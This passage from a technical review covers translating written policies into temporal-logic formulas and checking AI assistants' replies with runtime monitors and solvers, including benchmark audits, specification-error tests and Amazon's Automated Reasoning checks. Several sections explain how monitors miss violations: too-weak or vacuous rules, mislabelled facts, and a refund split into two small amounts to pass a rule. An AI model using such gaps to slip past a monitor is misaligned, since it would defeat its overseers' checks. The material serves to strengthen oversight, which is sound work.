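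Andresel and colleagues wanted models small enough for a company to run on its own computers, so that it needn't send a confidential policy to an outside provider. Their system, LTLGuard, retrieves similar worked examples, restricts the model to valid symbols and returns any parsing errors to it. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 68.5% to 78.6%. Weaker models gained more. Mistral-7B's score rose from 7.1% to 40.0%, which is still too low to be useful.

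### How scoring misleads

Comparing a formula with a reference answer character by character rejects correct translations that are written differently. For example, `□(pain → ◇number)` and `¬◇(pain ∧ □¬number)` mean the same thing. Bayat's, Quansah's and Saha's teams therefore use the program Spot to test whether two formulas accept exactly the same traces.

Comparing a model's formula with a reference formula only works if both use the same propositions. A model that writes `chest_pain` instead of `pain` may have translated the rule correctly and still fail the comparison. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) therefore sends every formula that isn't an exact match to a model judge, so its accuracy figures depend partly on that judge.

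Reference answers can also be wrong, or right under only one reading. One requirement in Andresel and colleagues' tests is that the system shall eventually reach a safe state. The reference formula, `□◇safe`, requires it to keep returning to a safe state forever. The model's answer, `◇safe`, was marked wrong, although most people would probably consider it the better translation. In the set of 36 difficult requirements, one sentence is so garbled that nobody could work out its meaning even with the reference formula.

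Overlap between worked examples and test requirements is a more serious problem. LTLGuard scored 75.0% on those 36 requirements, but its example library contained close matches for 15 of them. Without those matches, it scored 50.0%, or 63.9% if other plausible readings count as correct.

Saha and colleagues audited four existing benchmarks and removed 154 of the 318 test items (48.43%). Ambiguity explains fewer than half of the removals:

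- 76 items were exact copies of training examples.
- 60 had more than one reasonable reading of the timing.
- 18 had a formula that was wrong, trivially true or false, or different in meaning on finite traces.

Many of the timing problems concern words like "first". If a robot must first go to A, then proceed to B and stay there, the benchmarks consistently allowed it to pass through B on the way to A. Saha and colleagues think this should not be allowed, because whoever wrote the requirement must have chosen the word "first" for a reason. A general model has to guess the convention that a system trained on the benchmark can learn.

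NeuroSTAR scored 96.4% and 100% on the two sets after these items were removed, up from 87.8% and 75.8%. Removing them seems fair for measuring translation skill, but real policies also contain ambiguous sentences, and nobody removes those before the monitor runs. The underlying models also account for most of the accuracy. With ordinary prompting, they averaged 93.4% and 97.4% on the same reduced sets, so comparing candidates gained about three requirements out of 84 and one out of 49.

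Correcting a benchmark can also bias scores in the models' favour. Bayat and colleagues reviewed only the sentences that every model had failed, and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases in their benchmark. This raised average scores by 9 to 11 percentage points. The original sentences may well have been faulty, but correcting only sentences that every model had failed could hardly lower any score.

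### When the translator has to invent the propositions

Most of these tests supply the propositions, so the model only has to combine them, but a written policy doesn't list its propositions. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract symbols with places that a robot could visit, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 48.4%, compared with about 68% on the abstract version. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models write their own propositions and found 29 formulas that contained a badly formed proposition. Models often combined several conditions in one proposition, or created separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" instead of negating one.

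Saha and colleagues faced the problem on a larger scale in Virginia's driving code, whose sections average 273 words, compared with nine for the robot instructions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the law and produce a vocabulary of 352 propositions, which NeuroSTAR used to translate the 108 sections that had no formula. The initial candidate formulas were all equivalent for only 25% of sections, compared with 87% of the robot instructions.

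The section on aggressive driving, § 46.2-868.1, shows what happens when the vocabulary is too coarse. The law describes several kinds of behaviour, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR's formula is:

`□¬ego_aggressive_driving`

("Ego" is the car under observation.) The formula is well formed and arguably correct, but it puts the whole law into one proposition. Whoever builds the labeller must still define aggressive driving, which the formula was supposed to do. A more precise translation would need separate propositions such as `speeding` and `following_too_closely`, and a distance at which following becomes too close. Saha and colleagues call this lack of suitable propositions the main limitation of their results. The library also often lacks propositions for particular speeds or named roads.

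The same thing can happen with an assistant's policy, if a model turns "Never give unsafe medical advice" into `□¬unsafe_advice`.

A richer vocabulary doesn't guarantee a good formula either. Section 46.2-829 says that when an emergency vehicle approaches with its lights and siren on, other drivers must pull over as quickly as conditions permit and stay there until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. Saha and colleagues present NeuroSTAR's version as an example of its strengths. With shorter names, it reads:

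`□((siren ∧ ¬officer) → ◇(pulled_over ∧ (pulled_over W (¬siren ∨ officer))))`

This covers the officer and the duty to remain stopped, but `◇` only requires the driver to pull over at some point. A driver could ignore an ambulance until it passes, then pull over a mile later to read a message. That would satisfy the formula, because `pulled_over` would be true and `siren` false at that moment. The formula has no proposition for "as quickly as conditions permit". If we add `had_chance`, meaning that the driver has had a safe opportunity to stop since the siren began, the rule could be `□((siren ∧ ¬officer ∧ had_chance) → pulled_over)`. This formula is simpler, but someone has to define a safe opportunity and find a way to detect it.

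The study's evaluation could miss such an error. There were no reference formulas, so for each formula, reviewers looked at one trace that violated it and judged whether the trace also broke the law. It did for 89 of 106 sections (84%). A driver who never stops for the ambulance violates both the formula and the law, so the formula above could pass this check. The check can detect a formula that forbids something legal but not one that permits something illegal, which is the more dangerous error in a safety monitor.

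Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model a list of propositions in advance, which takes developers time but leaves the model less to invent. For an assistant that acts through tools, much of the list already exists in the names and parameters of the tool calls. For an assistant that gives advice in prose, someone who knows the subject has to write the list.

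## Testing whether the formula says what was meant

A well-formed formula can still differ from the requirement it came from. The monitor can't detect this, so someone has to test the formula itself, preferably before deployment.

### Five specification errors

Suppose an airline's assistant may refund more than $50 only after a manager has approved it. The formula `□((refund ∧ amount > 50) → ◆approved)` captures this fairly well. An engineer could get it wrong in five ways:

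| Error | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | `□((refund ∧ amount > 500) → ◆approved)` | Misses a $200 refund that nobody approved |
| Too strict | `□(refund → ◆approved)` | Raises a false alarm on a $20 refund |
| Vacuous | `□((refund ∧ amount < −50) → ◆approved)` | Never triggers, because the refund tool records positive amounts |
| Contradictory | `□link ∧ □¬link` | Flags every conversation, because one rule requires a link to the refund form in each reply and another bans links |
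| Redundant | `□((refund ∧ amount > 100) → ◆approved)`, next to the correct rule | Repeats some alarms and adds none |

People tend to notice a rule that is too strict or contradictory, because customers complain when the assistant refuses a $20 refund. A rule that is too loose or vacuous is harder to notice. Customers are unlikely to complain about receiving $200 without approval, and a vacuous rule produces a log with no violations, just as a well-behaved assistant would. A redundant rule does little harm, though one of the two limits may be a typing error.

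Vacuous formulas are common in first drafts, at least in hardware. Ilan Beer and colleagues, who verified chip designs at IBM, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. They found that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the description of its environment. The rate could be quite different for rules about chatbots, since these results come from one company's work on chips.

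A runtime monitor can count how often each rule's trigger becomes true. If the count is still zero after a month, the rule may be broken, or its subject, such as chest pain, may not have come up. An engineer can then stage a conversation that ought to trigger the rule and see whether it does.

### Misreadings of temporal logic

Some errors arise because the person writing the formula misunderstands the logic. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that began after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team tested two classes of students (57 and 11 people) and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. When they wrote formulas from English sentences, both classes got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. Describing formulas in English was easier, with error rates of 23% and 24%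 for the two classes and 15% for the researchers.

The most common writing error was leaving out "always". Others involved "until" and "eventually". The table applies some of these errors to rules for an assistant:

| What someone writes | What they probably mean | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `ship → ◆paid` | `□(ship → ◆paid)` | The rule covers only the first step |
| `music U agent` | `music U (agent ∧ ¬music)` | The hold music may keep playing after the agent answers |
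| `◇(charge ∧ ○□¬charge)` | `◇charge ∧ □(charge → ○□¬charge)` | A customer charged three times passes an "exactly once" rule |

Many students also forgot that `x U y` requires y to happen eventually, just as the shop's `¬ship U paid` requires payment to happen eventually. Nine of the 11 students in the smaller class made this mistake when describing formulas.

People also added unnecessary operators, as in `□red U ¬red` for a light that stays on until it goes off. `□red` requires the light to stay on forever, so it can never go off later. The formula therefore holds only if the light is off at the first step. Greenman and colleagues, who specialise in misreadings of LTL, appear to overlook this case when they call the formula unsatisfiable.

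Monitors read finite traces, which bring further traps. For example, `□○logged` on an infinite trace means that every step after the first is logged. On a finite trace it is always false, because the last step has no next step. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, tested people on such differences, and gave novices a test on ordinary LTL. Participants also judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula:

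| Group | Judged a trace wrongly | Described a formula wrongly | Wrote a wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 students on a temporal logic course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students on the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from an expert symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 novices, before any lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 novices, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so the rows aren't comparable. The questions concentrate on known difficulties, and people answered without running their formulas, so error rates on routine rules are probably lower. But every group did best at judging traces, although these were yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess. This suggests showing a reviewer example traces as well as the formula.

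### Auditing the dialysis requirements with a solver

An SMT solver can find some specification errors without any examples. Hall and Eiers's system, VERIMED, translates all 64 of the dialysis machine's safety requirements into one set of constraints with 85 shared variables, such as pressures, temperatures and whether an alarm is on. The requirements need to share variables because the solver can't compare two rules that use different names for the same pressure.

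Most of the requirements have the form `p → q`. For example, if a rapid infusion is running and its volume exceeds 400 mL (p), the alarm is on (q). Let C stand for background facts, such as that flow rates are never negative, and let M stand for C together with all the requirements. VERIMED then asks four questions about the set:

| Question | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can all the requirements hold together? | A state that satisfies `M` | Yes |
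| Can the trigger ever occur? | A state that satisfies `C ∧ p` | Yes, for all 39 conditional requirements |
| Is it possible to break the requirement? | A state that satisfies `C ∧ p ∧ ¬q` | Yes, for all 64 |
| Do the other requirements already guarantee it? | No state that satisfies the others and `p ∧ ¬q` | Yes, for 2 of 64 |

For a requirement without a trigger, the solver uses the requirement's negation instead of `p ∧ ¬q`. The two redundant rules were the backup rule about low pressure and a rule for fluid whose conductivity leaves the permitted range. The second is redundant because, under another requirement, the conductivity never leaves that range.

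The second question would expose the airline's vacuous rule if C includes the fact that refunds are positive. None of the four questions would expose the rule with $500 instead of $50, because that rule is consistent, can trigger, can be broken and doesn't follow from anything else. Nothing in the solver's input shows which amount the airline wanted.

VERIMED found the 12 ambiguous requirements by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalise each of the 64 requirements five times. To compare two formulas f and g, the solver searches for a state that satisfies one but not the other (`f ∧ ¬g` or `g ∧ ¬f`). For the fluid temperature, it finds the two ends of the range. The model receives these values and rewrites the requirement, in this case by adding the word "inclusive". After rewriting, each of the 12 produced a single formula.

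Agreement among the samples isn't agreement with the engineer, however. One original requirement has a pump deliver anti-clotting medicine "at the set rate or set volume". The rewritten version says "at exactly the set rate" and no longer mentions volume. The samples now agree, but on a requirement that has lost one of its two options. VERIMED passes rewritten requirements to the user for review, and this example shows why the user should read them. (The paper counts 14 distinct formulas for that requirement, which five samples can't produce, so its counts need some caution.)

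From the start, the samples can also share a reading that the engineer would reject. Hall and Eiers' method encodes "if" as `p → q`, so repeated samples will rarely differ on whether it also means "only if", a question that split practitioners almost evenly in Fischbach and colleagues' survey.

Hall and Eiers also produced 256 deliberately faulty versions of requirements, based on kinds of failure in US reports about dialysis machines, such as suppressed alarms and wrong values. In 249 cases (97.3%), the faulty version's formula was not equivalent to the original's. In a separate test, they wrote one fault by hand for each of the 64 requirements, formalised the faulty text and detected 63 of the faults.

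Both tests compare the faulty formula with the original, which an engineer who has only a faulty first draft doesn't have. They therefore show that the system notices changed requirements, but give little evidence about whether it would find a mistake in the first formalisation. The four questions alone would be a weak substitute for comparison with the original. In the hand-written test, all 64 faulty sets remained consistent, including one that reversed a rule requiring disconnection and an alarm when the fluid is too cold.

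To check that its translations preserved meaning, the system turned each formula back into English, formalised that English again, and checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. All 64 dialysis formulas passed. Of the 144 requirements for a pump that delivers pain relief, 135 passed at first, and the other nine passed after one round of repair. The mismatches included dropped "else" branches and mixed-up alarm values. This is decent evidence that the translations are stable, but a wrong formula would also pass if the model described it accurately.

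The last experiment used the finished specification to correct a model's answers. It had 65 questions such as what the machine must do when the fluid reaches 43°C during start-up (disconnect the fluid, switch to bypass and sound an alarm). The solver checked each answer, and the model had up to five attempts to repair a rejected one:

| Feedback after a rejected answer | Answers the solver finally accepted |
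|---|---|
| None | 55.4% |
| A message that the answer was rejected | 58.5% |
| The requirements it violated | 80.0% |
| Those requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% |

The counterexample is a specific machine state in which the answer breaks a requirement. In all four conditions, 46% to 54% of first attempts succeeded, so the feedback explains most of the difference. But an "accepted" answer is one that is consistent with the specification the model generated. If that specification had set the temperature limit at 45°C, an answer that omitted the alarm at 43°C could have counted as correct.

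Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they measure faithfulness only indirectly. Their constraints also describe one moment at a time, so a requirement that a pump stop and stay stopped becomes a statement about the pump's current state.

### Sufficient and necessary formulas

Few formulas match the intent exactly, so the direction of the error matters. In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) call a formula *sufficient* if everything that satisfies it also meets the requirement, and *necessary* if everything that meets the requirement satisfies it. For the airline, a rule that requires approval above $20 is sufficient, and one that requires it above $500 is only necessary.

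A formula that a monitor enforces must be sufficient, meaning at least as strict as the intent, or the monitor will let violations through. People who rely on the policy without enforcing it can use a necessary formula, meaning one no stricter than the intent. For example, if the assistant complies with the policy, the airline's accountants can assume that every refund above $500 has approval, but not that every refund above $20 does.

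Acar and Goldweber's main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." A language model might formalise "authenticated" in four ways:

| Candidate | What every request must have |
|---|---|
| A | A certificate and a signed token for payments |
| B | A certificate and an approved network address |
| C | A certificate |
| D | Any valid credential |

Formulas A and B are each stricter than C, and C is stricter than D. A solver works out this order and stores it as an *entailment graph*, with an arrow from each formula to every weaker one. To find the weakest sufficient formula, the software starts at the strictest candidates and follows the arrows as far as it safely can.

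Each move requires answering only one question, whether all the cases it adds meet the requirement. Moving from A to C adds the cases in `C ∧ ¬A`, where every request has a certificate but some lack the token. If all those cases count as authenticated, C is also sufficient. A language model, which the paper calls the *oracle*, answers the question from the English requirement and a description of the circumstances. A similar search upwards from the weakest candidates finds the strictest necessary formula.

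The answer depends on the circumstances:

- A service that takes card payments over an open network must prove authorisation for each payment and can't list every customer's address. Both searches end at A, so no ambiguity remains.
- On a trusted internal network without compliance rules, any valid credential is enough, and the search for a sufficient formula goes down to D.
- If regulations demand two independent layers of protection, A and B are each sufficient, and the paper gives C as necessary. The gap between them raises a question for the author: does any second layer count, or only a token or an approved address?

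The claim that C is necessary in the last case looks doubtful, because a token plus an approved address would provide two layers without a certificate. A monitor that enforces A or B would still be safe, but anyone who assumed that every request had a certificate could be wrong.

One test case requires logging for all methods in part of a web service. Of ten candidate formulas, four were equivalent to "if any methods exist, they all have logging", which a service with no methods passes automatically. Three others also required at least one method to exist, which was the intended reading. A vote would have chosen the unsafe formula, but the graph search chose the stricter one.

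Acar and Goldweber started with 64 deployment rules for Amazon's cloud services. For 44 of them, all the candidates were equivalent. On the other 20, a human expert judged the formula that each method chose:

| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Stricter but safe | Unsafe | Rejected all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
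| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Same oracle without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The last row is the most informative because it uses the same model to judge whole formulas one at a time. The model apparently does better when it only has to judge the difference between two formulas. But the test is small, with twenty cases from one company's products.

A larger study covered 152 statements, many of them altered versions of the original rules. The researchers confirmed three unsafe choices in which the oracle had wrongly approved a weaker formula. In two of these, the formula accepted "enabled" as an encryption setting, but the software recognises only "ENABLED", so a file system could have gone unencrypted. The true number of unsafe choices may be higher, because people inspected only the 13 choices flagged by the same language model that served as the oracle.

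In the other ten flagged cases, no candidate was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber count these as abstentions, which gives a safety rate of at most 98.0%. But in all ten cases their software returned a formula that was too weak, because it treats the strictest candidates as sufficient without checking. A user would have received at least 13 unsafe formulas, so 91.4% seems the fairer upper bound.

A computer-checked proof shows that every formula the method selects is sufficient, however poor the candidates are, provided the oracle is *sound*, meaning that it never approves a step it should refuse. Wrongly refusing a step is less serious, because the search then stops early at a formula that is stricter than necessary. In the 20-case study the oracle approved 30 steps. A solver could decide 23 of them, and 22 were correct. This is a good record, but the one wrong approval means the oracle was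 not sound. The solver also needed the expert's formula to check the steps.

A sufficient formula can also be too strict to be useful. In the larger study, a method that combined all the candidates into one very strict rule passed the safety check on all 152 statements. A monitor that blocks every refund also meets the airline's requirement, so tests need to include refunds it should allow.

### A test procedure

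No single test covers all these errors, but four low-effort tests together cover many of them. The airline's formula is again the example, shortened to `□(big → ◆approved)`, where `big` means a refund above $50.

**Boundary cases.** The engineer writes short traces close to the limits of the rule, and the policy's author judges each one before seeing the monitor's verdict. Each trace begins with the first event listed:

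| Trace | Author | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| $50 refund, no approval | acceptable | no violation |
| $51 refund, no approval | violation | violation |
| $80 refund, then approval | violation | violation |
| $20 refund, then $80 refund, no approval | violation | violation |
| Approval, then $80 refund | acceptable | no violation |
| Approval, then $80 refund, then $90 refund | violation | no violation |

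The formula misses the violation in the last trace because it lets a single approval cover every later refund, just as one payment covered the shop's second kettle. Boundary cases are good for finding wrong limits, wrong order and rules that never trigger, but not problems in situations that nobody thought to write down. A solver can suggest traces on which several candidate formulas disagree.

**Planted faults.** The engineer now damages the formula on purpose and reruns the traces. Replacing `> 50` with `≥ 50` changes the verdict on the first trace, and replacing ◆ with ◇ changes it on the third. Removing □ changes it only on the fourth, so without that trace the most common error in Greenman and colleagues' study would have gone unnoticed. If a planted fault changes no verdict, the engineer should add a trace that exposes it, unless the damaged formula is equivalent to the original. This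 tests how thorough the traces are, but it can't show that the original formula was right.

In **back-translation**, a language model that hasn't seen the requirement describes the formula in English, and the author compares this description with the requirement. This can reveal a dropped condition or a reversed "if". The comparison has to be with the original English. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested a version that instead turns the description back into a formula and compares the two formulas. It rejected only 22% and 16% of planted faults on two sets of logic puzzles, because translating an accurate description of a faulty formula reproduces the fault. A method that compared the two English texts clause by clause rejected 86% and 98%, but it also rejected nearly half of the correct formulas on the first set.

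Those figures come from small, older models, so a current one would probably do better. But any model may describe a sensible rule when the formula states an odd one. Back-translation also doesn't test whether the labeller applies a proposition as intended. It will render `approved` as "a manager has approved the refund" even if the labeller accepts approval from anyone.

Clark and Katz's own system uses a solver, rather than a model, to reach the verdict. It derives possible readings of a sentence from a hand-built English grammar, and the solver checks whether the formula matches one of them. The system made almost no errors on their benchmarks, but it sometimes abstains. Its logic has no arithmetic or temporal operators, so it couldn't check the refund rule. It can also approve a reading that is grammatical but unlikely. In one pattern, it accepted "no A is P" as a formalisation of "some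 A is not P", which would turn "some refunds are not allowed" into a ban on all refunds.

**Expert review.** Someone who knows the airline's business reads the rule, the definition of each proposition and the test results. This person may ask what happens if the assistant splits a $90 refund into two of $45, which satisfies the formula and the written policy but defeats the policy's purpose. The other three tests would probably miss that because they use the written requirement as their standard. A second reviewer who knows temporal logic should read the formula. This reviewer should also have the traces, because 15% of the researchers' descriptions in Greenman and colleagues' study were wrong.

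## Extracting checkable facts from free text

A formula that passes every test still gives wrong verdicts if the labeller supplies wrong facts. Suppose an airline's assistant writes "I've put the $80 back on your card" and the labeller doesn't recognise this as a refund. The rule that refunds above $50 need approval then doesn't trigger. Improving the formula can't fix this, because the monitor receives only the labels. The labeller therefore limits how reliable the check can be.

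### How a labeller misreads a reply

Let the proposition `refund` mean "the reply tells the customer that they will get money back". A search for the word "refund" gets all of these replies wrong:

| Difficulty | Reply | Word search | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "There's no refund on this fare." | true | false |
| Hypothetical | "With a flexible ticket, you'd have got a refund." | true | false |
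| Implied promise | "Send the form and the money will reach you by Friday." | false | true |
| Earlier turn | "Yes, and the same goes for your other booking." | false | true, if the earlier turn promised a refund |
| Missing information | "You'll get a refund if we cancelled your flight." | true | unknown until someone checks the flight |

A language model handles most such sentences, but it still makes mistakes. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy, and its customer guidance describes many of these mistakes. One comes from variable names that already contain a negative. To record that someone could report on time, a model has to negate `timelyReportingNotFeasible`, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* warns that models often drop one of the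 two negatives. Naming variables positively avoids the problem.

Whether a checker should ignore hypotheticals depends on the kind of text. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a monitor for models' step-by-step reasoning, with instructions not to flag speculation such as "Maybe X is true". That makes sense for reasoning, but in a reply to a customer, "maybe just skip the deposit" is advice despite the "maybe".

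Some systems resolve references to earlier turns by rewriting each sentence so that it makes sense alone, but Kekatos and colleagues note that this leaves other gaps. For example, "They're refundable" might become "Saver tickets are refundable", which still doesn't specify whether all Saver tickets are refundable, or until when.

Numbers can also be mistranslated. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of "2 years" of service becoming `tenureMonths = 2`, which records two years as two months. A model may also record 5% as either 5 or 0.05. The remedy is to state units and conversions in the variable's written description. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation.

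A fact can also be lost because no proposition represents it. In an example from the same guide, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may mark the statement as valid. It will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but that warning only helps if someone reads it.

### Facts the text doesn't give

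When a fact is missing, the monitor can treat it as false (the *closed-world assumption*) or keep it as unknown (the *open-world assumption*). Treating it as false works when the source is complete. If the payment system logs every payment and the log has no entry, the customer hasn't paid. But a conversation is rarely a complete record. A parent may not mention a child's age, for example, and the monitor should then keep the age as unknown.

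The choice changes the verdict on the children's dosing rule, `(dose ∧ child) → refer`. Suppose the reply gives a dose:

| `child` | `refer` | If unknown counts as false | If unknown stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | true | no violation | no violation |
| unknown | false | no violation | unknown |
| true | unknown | violation | unknown |

Treating the unknown as false may miss a violation in the middle row and raise a false alarm in the last. A single default can therefore be too lax for one proposition and too strict for another in the same rule. If the monitor keeps the value as unknown, it can often still reach a verdict, as in the top row, where the referral satisfies the rule whatever the patient's age. Otherwise it has to report the result as unknown. This differs from the "undecided" verdict on an unfinished trace, because the missing fact may never arrive.

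The labeller also has to distinguish "false" from "no evidence", which a single yes-or-no question doesn't allow. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) uses two prompts, one asking whether the model can verify a statement and one asking whether it can refute it. If the model can do neither, the statement is unknown. If it answers yes to both, its evidence conflicts and a person should probably review the statement. This requires a second model call for every statement.

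### RvLLM and the chewing-gum rule

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RVLLM*, describe a monitor that keeps unknown facts unknown. Experts write its rules in a small language called ESL (Expert Specification Language). Each rule has an "if" part and a "then" part, built from predicates, which are propositions with a slot for a person or thing. The expert also describes each predicate in English. Singapore's railway regulations, for instance, ban chewing gum anywhere on railway premises, which becomes:

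`InRailway(x) → ¬ChewGum(x)`

The system, RvLLM, then works in four steps:

1. **Interpretation.** A language model, which the paper calls the perception agent, lists the people and things in the text and labels the predicates. In one story, Alex chews gum on a train and the gum flies out onto a stranger's shirt. Both people are on railway premises, Alex is chewing gum, and whether the stranger is chewing gum is unknown.
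2. **Normalisation.** RvLLM puts each person into the rule and splits complicated rules into simple ones with a single conclusion.
3. **Forward chaining.** It applies the rules repeatedly to derive new facts. The rule implies that Alex isn't chewing gum, which contradicts the label, so RvLLM reports an inconsistency.
4. **Follow-up question.** If a derived fact is new, RvLLM asks the model under observation whether it is true.

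The last step is most useful for arithmetic. Suppose a model outputs that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Multiplying both numbers by 10 preserves their order, so RvLLM derives that 151.2 is greater than 152 and queries the model to check this. If the output is no, it contradicts the first one. The step works less well for laws. The chewing-gum rule also implies that the stranger isn't chewing gum, but the rule is poor evidence of that because people sometimes break laws.

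Zhang and colleagues tested RvLLM on three tasks. For the railway law, a researcher spent three days encoding 31 of the 53 regulations. Models then checked 304 short scenarios for violations, 280 of which contained one. Adding RvLLM raised the share of violations caught by 16 to 50 percentage points, for example from 57.7% to 81.1% for GPT-4.1. However, the combined system counted a violation if either the model or RvLLM reported one, so adding RvLLM could not lower the detection rate or the false alarm rate. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, false alarms rose from none to 17.4% of the harmless scenarios.

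RvLLM caught nearly all of the models' wrong answers on 100 number comparisons. But with the small Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to do its own labelling, interpretation failed on all 100 questions, so there was nothing to check.

The third task, 40 inequalities from school examinations, shows most clearly how much the labeller matters. Zhang and colleagues wrote three specifications for common mistakes, which covered 61 of the errors that twelve models made. Using the same rules and solutions, RvLLM found 45 of the 61 with DeepSeek-V3 as the labeller but only 23 with Qwen 2.5 32B. All these models are now old, and a current one would probably extract more.

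### How labelling errors add up

If a labeller gets each proposition right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every proposition right 94% of the time when there are three (0.98³) and 67% of the time when there are twenty (0.98²⁰).

Errors are often not independent. If a labeller misunderstands who "they" refers to, it may get every proposition about that person wrong at once. Its mistakes then cluster in a few replies and leave more of the others free of errors. The possible range is wide:

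| Propositions | All correct, if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 60% | 98% |

The lowest figure applies if no two errors ever fall in the same reply, and the highest if they always occur together.

Shared errors are a more serious problem when, as a safeguard, several models label the same proposition. Three labellers that each err 2% of the time would all be wrong in about one case in 125,000 if their errors were independent, but in one case in 50 if they all misread the same sentences.

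Real translation errors do seem to be partly shared. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect bad translations on 950 formulas written by language models. All 950 produced the expected solver verdict, but 260 differed in meaning from the reference formula. Agreement among five repeated answers ranked a correct formula above a wrong one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker the team trained for this task reached 96%. On a set of disputed cases, though, it matched the majority opinion of a panel of language models less well than an ordinary model judge did. It may therefore have learned the conventions of the reference formulas as much as the meaning of the English.

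Disagreement between translations of the same text is still a useful warning that a translation may be wrong. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) generates ten translations of each text and groups those with the same meaning. The largest group is likely to be correct when it dominates, but is much less reliable when the translations are spread evenly across groups.

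### How Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon's service also relies on agreement between translations. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, describe its design and test results in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

A company uploads its policy. The software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into rules and variables with English descriptions. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and tries again. The software then merges variables with similar meanings, so that rules from different passages can refer to the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

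Someone who knows the policy can then vet the result, although this step is optional. The service flags unused variables and contradictory rules, displays the rules in plain "if … then …" English, and runs test questions with known answers. A solver can generate more test cases. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) announced tests drawn from the policy document, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced links from each rule to the original text. The links seem especially useful because they let a reviewer compare a rule with its source without knowing any logic.

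When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is `fund ≥ 50` and C is `entry_allowed`. The confidence score is the share of translations that imply "if P, then C" and are consistent with P. By default, all three must agree. A solver then checks P and C against the policy's rules, M, and the service reports one of seven findings for each claim. The examples below use the policy "Staff get parental leave if, and only if, they work full time and have served more than 12 months."

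| Finding | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P imply C | "You've worked full time for 18 months, so you qualify." |
| Invalid | M and P imply ¬C | "You've worked full time for 3 months, so you qualify." |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither | "You've worked here for 18 months, so you qualify." |
| Impossible | P contradicts M | "You work both full time and part time, so you qualify." |
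| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree | "They qualify", when it's unclear who "they" are |
| No translations | No variable fits the text | "The canteen opens at noon." |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long | A reply with hundreds of claims about benefits |

With a plain "if" in the policy, the answer about three months would be Satisfiable instead of Invalid.

The paper's main example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for five, but using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot says it isn't.

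| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.13 |
| After the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.13 |
| Visitor spends | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.13 cash = $32.13 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

With 15 credits, the visitor can get in with six cents to spare. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both approved the chatbot's answer because they assumed the capped discount made credits a bad deal. The service reported Satisfiable and gave one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't.

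"Invalid" would arguably have been a better finding. Someone who asks "can I visit?" wants to know whether there is any way to visit, and there is. But the service's logic has no quantifiers, so it can't express "there is some number of credits that works". The translation became "entry is not allowed", with the number of credits unspecified. The service still did not approve the answer, and its scenarios show the chatbot what it missed.

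### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents. Nobody had vetted the policies. Of the answers, 377 were correct. They produced most of the others by altering correct answers, for instance by removing a condition or reversing a "yes". Each method judged every answer three times, making 1,689 decisions, of which 1,131 were on correct answers and 558 on the rest.

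| Method | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | False approvals (of 558) | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Three model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
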